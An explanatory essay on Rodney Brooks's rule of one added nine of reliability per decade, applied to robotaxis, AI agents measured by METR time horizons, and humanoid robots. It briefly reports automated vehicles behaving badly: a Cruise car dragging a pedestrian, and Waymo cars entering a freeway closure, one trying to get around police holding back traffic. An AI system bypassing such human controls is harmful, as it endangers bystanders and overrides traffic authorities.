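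Cruise's cars were also programmed to respond cautiously, and in one case this made a crash much worse. In 2023 a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit the person and dragged them about 20 feet while pulling over, usually the right thing to do after a collision. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets over traffic jams, interference with emergency responses and occasional injuries to bystanders. General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024, after spending nearly a decade and $10 billion on it.

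### Failures that many cars share

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked many intersections. In an explanation Brooks quotes in his January 2026 scorecard, Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

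Remote assistance works well when cars get into trouble at different times. The staffing described above provides one assistant for every 43 cars in the fleet. If all 43 ask at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits more than 20 minutes. This weakness appears when the same problem makes many cars need help at once, so an average rate of requests would not reveal it.

The aftermath fits Brooks's account of how robots improve. Waymo said that its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages, so the problem emerged only when a big outage hit a big fleet. The company then began updating every car to recognise a power cut and proceed more decisively. Brooks suspects that Waymo is solving the problem by removing a safety feature. If he is right, the cars will need less help but may take more risks, so they could gain nines of reliability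 in finishing trips but lose some in safety.

Freeways leave less room for that trade, since a car that stops in a fast lane is itself a hazard. Waymo withdrew from them on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks, and later returned. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

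By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). Unlike human drivers, who make mistakes individually, cars that run the same software can all have the same fault on the same day. Once engineers have a software fix, it can reach all the cars just as quickly.

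## Applying the rule to AI agents and humanoid robots

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as finding and fixing a bug. They have no grippers that can slip or batteries that can run down, so they avoid most of the physical problems on which Brooks bases his rule, while humanoid robots face all of them. If those problems are why robots gain nines slowly, agents should gain nines much faster than humanoids.

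### Brooks's version for software

Brooks has a separate set of laws for AI. The third, from *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, is that without careful limits on where people use an AI system, there will be "a long tail of special cases that take decades to discover and fix". He calls the fixes "AI-complete", which he explained to a reader as roughly meaning that each fix needs a more powerful AI system than it would produce.

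Brooks contrasts driving with chess. Claude Shannon outlined a chess program in 1950, and by the 1990s a computer had beaten the world champion, largely because faster chips let programs search further ahead. Brute force worked because chess has a fixed set of pieces, whereas drivers can meet unfamiliar objects such as tumbleweeds and sheets of flying styrofoam. Brooks argues that people cope with these by using abilities unrelated to driving. A system without such general abilities would need separate training for each rare event.

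That condition matters more now than when he wrote it. In the same essay, Brooks was certain that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's agents, "cannot reason at all". Their later results in mathematics and programming have made that claim outdated. An agent that can work out what to do in some unfamiliar situations doesn't need a separate fix for each of them, so a decade for each nine no longer follows so directly.

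The rule also doesn't apply to systems with a narrow enough job. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks praised coding assistants as an example of LLMs that companies had successfully boxed in, and he expects the important competition over the next ten years to be in building such boxes. Fast progress in programming therefore doesn't refute his rule, though it does mean the rule covers less.

Brooks gives no number of years per nine for AI, and no named writer appears to have applied his robot rule to AI timelines. Karpathy thinks software shares the problem, but he measures each nine in work rather than years. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) offers the closest comparison, contrasting AI agents with Waymo. Waymo made its cars reliable in a small, sunny area and then gradually expanded where they drove, whereas companies released agents that were far more capable than reliable. Skorburg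 treats this as a weakness of agents. Early release also means that agents get an enormous amount of use, which should help their makers find failures faster, according to the reliability engineers' model.

Brooks's two later essays are mostly about slow adoption. In August 2026 he wrote that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, even though copies cost nothing. His example is Linux, which began in 1991 and which Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He blames the delay on businesses that wait to see how others get on or don't want to change their practices. Neither reason has much to do with failure rates, so an agent with five nines of reliability could still wait years for customers. Witkin's *AI's Reliability Gap* likewise lists the messy work of redesigning jobs as a leading explanation for why AI has had so little visible effect on the economy.

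In his November essay, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks warns against assuming that a successful method will keep succeeding. Steam power repeatedly transformed the world for about two centuries, but around 1900 it stopped being the answer to new problems. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error, may also stop solving new problems, but he says nobody knows when. This is a reason to distrust any long extrapolation, including one from his own rule of one nine per decade.

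### Converting time horizons into nines

The case for faster gains rests largely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs.

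In January 2026 METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The estimate was 89 days when counting only from 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase the share of computing they devote to reinforcement learning so quickly.

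A longer horizon at 50% success is not a nine, but the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to connect the two. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

For a task of length t much shorter than h, the failure rate is about 0.69 × t/h. Making h ten times longer therefore cuts the failure rate on that task to a tenth, which adds one nine of reliability. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, or 1.2 years at 131 days per doubling. At that pace, agents would gain nines more than eight times as fast as Brooks's rule predicts for robots.

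Ord later accepted a correction from Gus Hamilton, whose analysis found that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The usual formula for a changing risk is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape parameter k is 1 when the risk of failure stays constant during a task and below 1 when the risk falls as the task goes on. With k = 0.6, making a task one-tenth as long reduces failures only to about a quarter, because many of them happen near the start. Gaining a nine then requires a horizon 46 times longer, or 5.5 doublings, which take about two years. That is still five times as fast as Brooks's rule.

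METR's time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 support the correction. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant risk of failure would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. A Weibull curve with k = 0.6 puts it at 21 minutes, which is closer to METR's estimate.

The trend has held up well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by year-end. Within two months METR, where she works, had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, found that superforecasters and AI researchers had both underestimated progress over 18 months, while AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The car executives on Brooks's list did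 far worse, so their record is a poor guide to forecasts about software.

Later checks have changed the horizons more than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

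### From 50% success to 99.9%

Nobody has measured a 99.9% horizon. Estimating one from METR's published results requires extending a curve far beyond the data, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which curve is chosen. The table below uses three curves, including the kind METR itself fits, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length. All three pass through GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the logistic curve also passes through its 80% horizon. The last column assumes that horizons keep doubling every 131 days from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

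| Curve | 80% horizon | 99.9% horizon | One-hour tasks at 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant risk | 44 minutes | 12 seconds | mid-2028 |
| Logistic | 25 minutes | 1.7 seconds | mid-2029 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 0.15 seconds | late 2030 |

At 80% the curves differ by a factor of two, and at 99.9% by a factor of almost 80. A person can't read the instructions in 0.15 seconds, so the figure doesn't describe any real task. The dates are closer together because fast doubling closes even large gaps in a few years. If LLMs had their lab demo when they became the next big thing in 2023, Brooks's rule would give 2033 or later.

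The dates are still unreliable, because they assume that failures keep getting rarer as tasks get shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without imposing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. For AI models, difficulty barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. On Fithian's curve, cutting a task from 30 minutes to 3 therefore adds very little reliability, whereas Ord's constant-risk model predicts a gain of most of a nine. One possible reason is that some failures, such as misreading the request, may be as common on short tasks as on long ones.

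METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that broken tasks would distort the result. One unsolvable task among 228 limits the average success rate to 99.6%, below the 99.9% needed for three nines. METR runs each task six times, but an agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts would still have a 53% chance of succeeding all six times. Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure.

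METR expects the horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess, but 80% reliability is only 0.7 of a nine, so the evidence covers less than a quarter of the distance to three nines (99.9%).

Long tasks cause a different problem, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In the January version, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured from people, and the rest were estimated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that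 these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

That update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming.

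AI agents also appear to do worse on ordinary work inside AI companies than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success. For the same models, he found that horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, compared with about 12 minutes in OpenAI's internal data and 9 in Google's.

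A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so it would delay every date in the table by only a little under two years. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. If that continues, each nine will also take longer. But four months is a short record, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

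### Why better agents can remain erratic

Brooks's customer wants the robot to succeed on the 8,354th attempt at the same job, whereas a time horizon averages over many jobs. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. On the rest, the result changed from one run to the next.

In *New Paper*, a post introducing their 2026 study of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that the AI industry has no good tools for measuring reliability or even a good definition of it. Their study proposes twelve metrics in four groups: whether an agent does the same thing when run again (consistency), whether it handles small changes such as a reworded request (robustness), whether it can predict its own failures, and how much damage those failures do. They tested 14 models on two sets of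 tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

An agent's average score can rise while its consistency stays the same. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, an agent always completes 30, never completes 30, and completes the other 40 half the time. It scores 50%. A better model always completes 50, never completes 10, and completes the other 40 half the time. The number of inconsistent tasks hasn't fallen because, as the model masters some, it starts to succeed occasionally at others it used to fail every time. The score rises to 70%, but a second run would still reverse the result on about 20 tasks.

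For a customer who only ever wanted the first 30 tasks, failures may have become much rarer, but a score for the whole set wouldn't show it. Whether agents feel more reliable therefore depends partly on whether people keep giving them the same work or, as most people probably do, move on to harder work as soon as they can.

Software agents can also retry failed tasks, which robots mostly can't. If a computer can check the result and each attempt has an 80% chance of success, three independent attempts give a 99.2% chance that at least one succeeds. But retrying helps only with erratic tasks, which the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. For GPT-5's middle group of tasks, unlimited attempts would raise success from about a half to about two-thirds, and the remaining third would fail every time. Like a robot, an agent has to succeed on the first attempt when its answer is hard to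 check or when a mistake, such as deleting files, can't be undone.

### Humanoid robots

In March 2025, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" throughout the ten years to the start of 2036. He expects walking humanoids to remain unsafe for people to be near over the same period unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. He also argues, less confidently, that learning may be the wrong approach to dexterity altogether.

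In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks listed twelve objections to humanoid companies' promises. The robots grasped objects very slowly, usually with a pinch. Company videos showed them handling objects on their own, but in every live demonstration a person controlled the hands remotely. The robots couldn't get up after a fall or recharge themselves, and their batteries lasted minutes. One chief executive nevertheless expected humanoids in 10% of American homes by 2030.

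Most of these are missing abilities rather than reliability problems, so extra nines would not help. A robot that cannot support an elderly person getting out of bed has no failure rate to reduce at that task, so the ten years that Brooks's rule predicts for each added nine have not begun.

Safety is harder still because an emergency stop can make things worse. Factory robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on the person who pressed the button. Lighter robots would do less harm, and Brooks notes that many companies are now building them, but they can't carry much.

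Another of the twelve objections was that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work. A humanoid that had done so could still be far from three nines (99.9%) of reliability. For example, it might pack car parts in a factory trial and succeed 96% of the time.

A 96% success rate is 1.4 nines. To reach three nines, or 99.9%, the robot would have to fail 40 times less often. At one part a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift with a 96% success rate, and about once every two shifts with 99.9%. If its attempts are independent, at 96% it has an even chance of completing 17 in a row. The number of attempts in such a trial also matters, since 96 successes in 100 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 90% to 98%.

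If that trial counted as the lab demo, Brooks's rule would put 99.9% reliability at least ten years later. In the exposure model, with a growth slope of 0.5, cutting failures by a factor of 40 takes 1,600 times the operating experience. That would take almost 11 years if total experience doubled each year, which is close to Brooks's decade, but just over three years if it grew tenfold each year.

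A new fleet can grow tenfold, but humanoids start at a disadvantage to chatbots. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks notes that the text for training LLMs already existed, whereas humanoid companies have to pay people to perform manual tasks while cameras and sensor gloves record them. Robots at work could supply that data much more cheaply, but customers have to want the robots first.

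The Star's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* (2025) reports that Chris Paxton, an AI and robotics researcher, disagreed with Brooks's September 2025 essay on humanoids. The best argument for faster progress is that learning robots can pool their experience. A thousand robots packing parts can all help train the same model, and a camera can check whether each part landed in the right slot, which makes the job suitable for reinforcement learning. Care work can't be checked this way, so factory robots could reach three nines years before home robots do.

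That would not necessarily prove Brooks wrong. He allows that dexterity "may improve markedly" by 2036 while remaining pathetic compared with a human hand, but he doesn't say how to measure either. He also expects companies to put their humanoids on wheels, replace many of the hands with simple grippers and still call them humanoids. A wheeled machine with two-fingered grippers that packs parts with 99.9% reliability would be a commercial success, and Brooks could still say his prediction about hands and legs had held.
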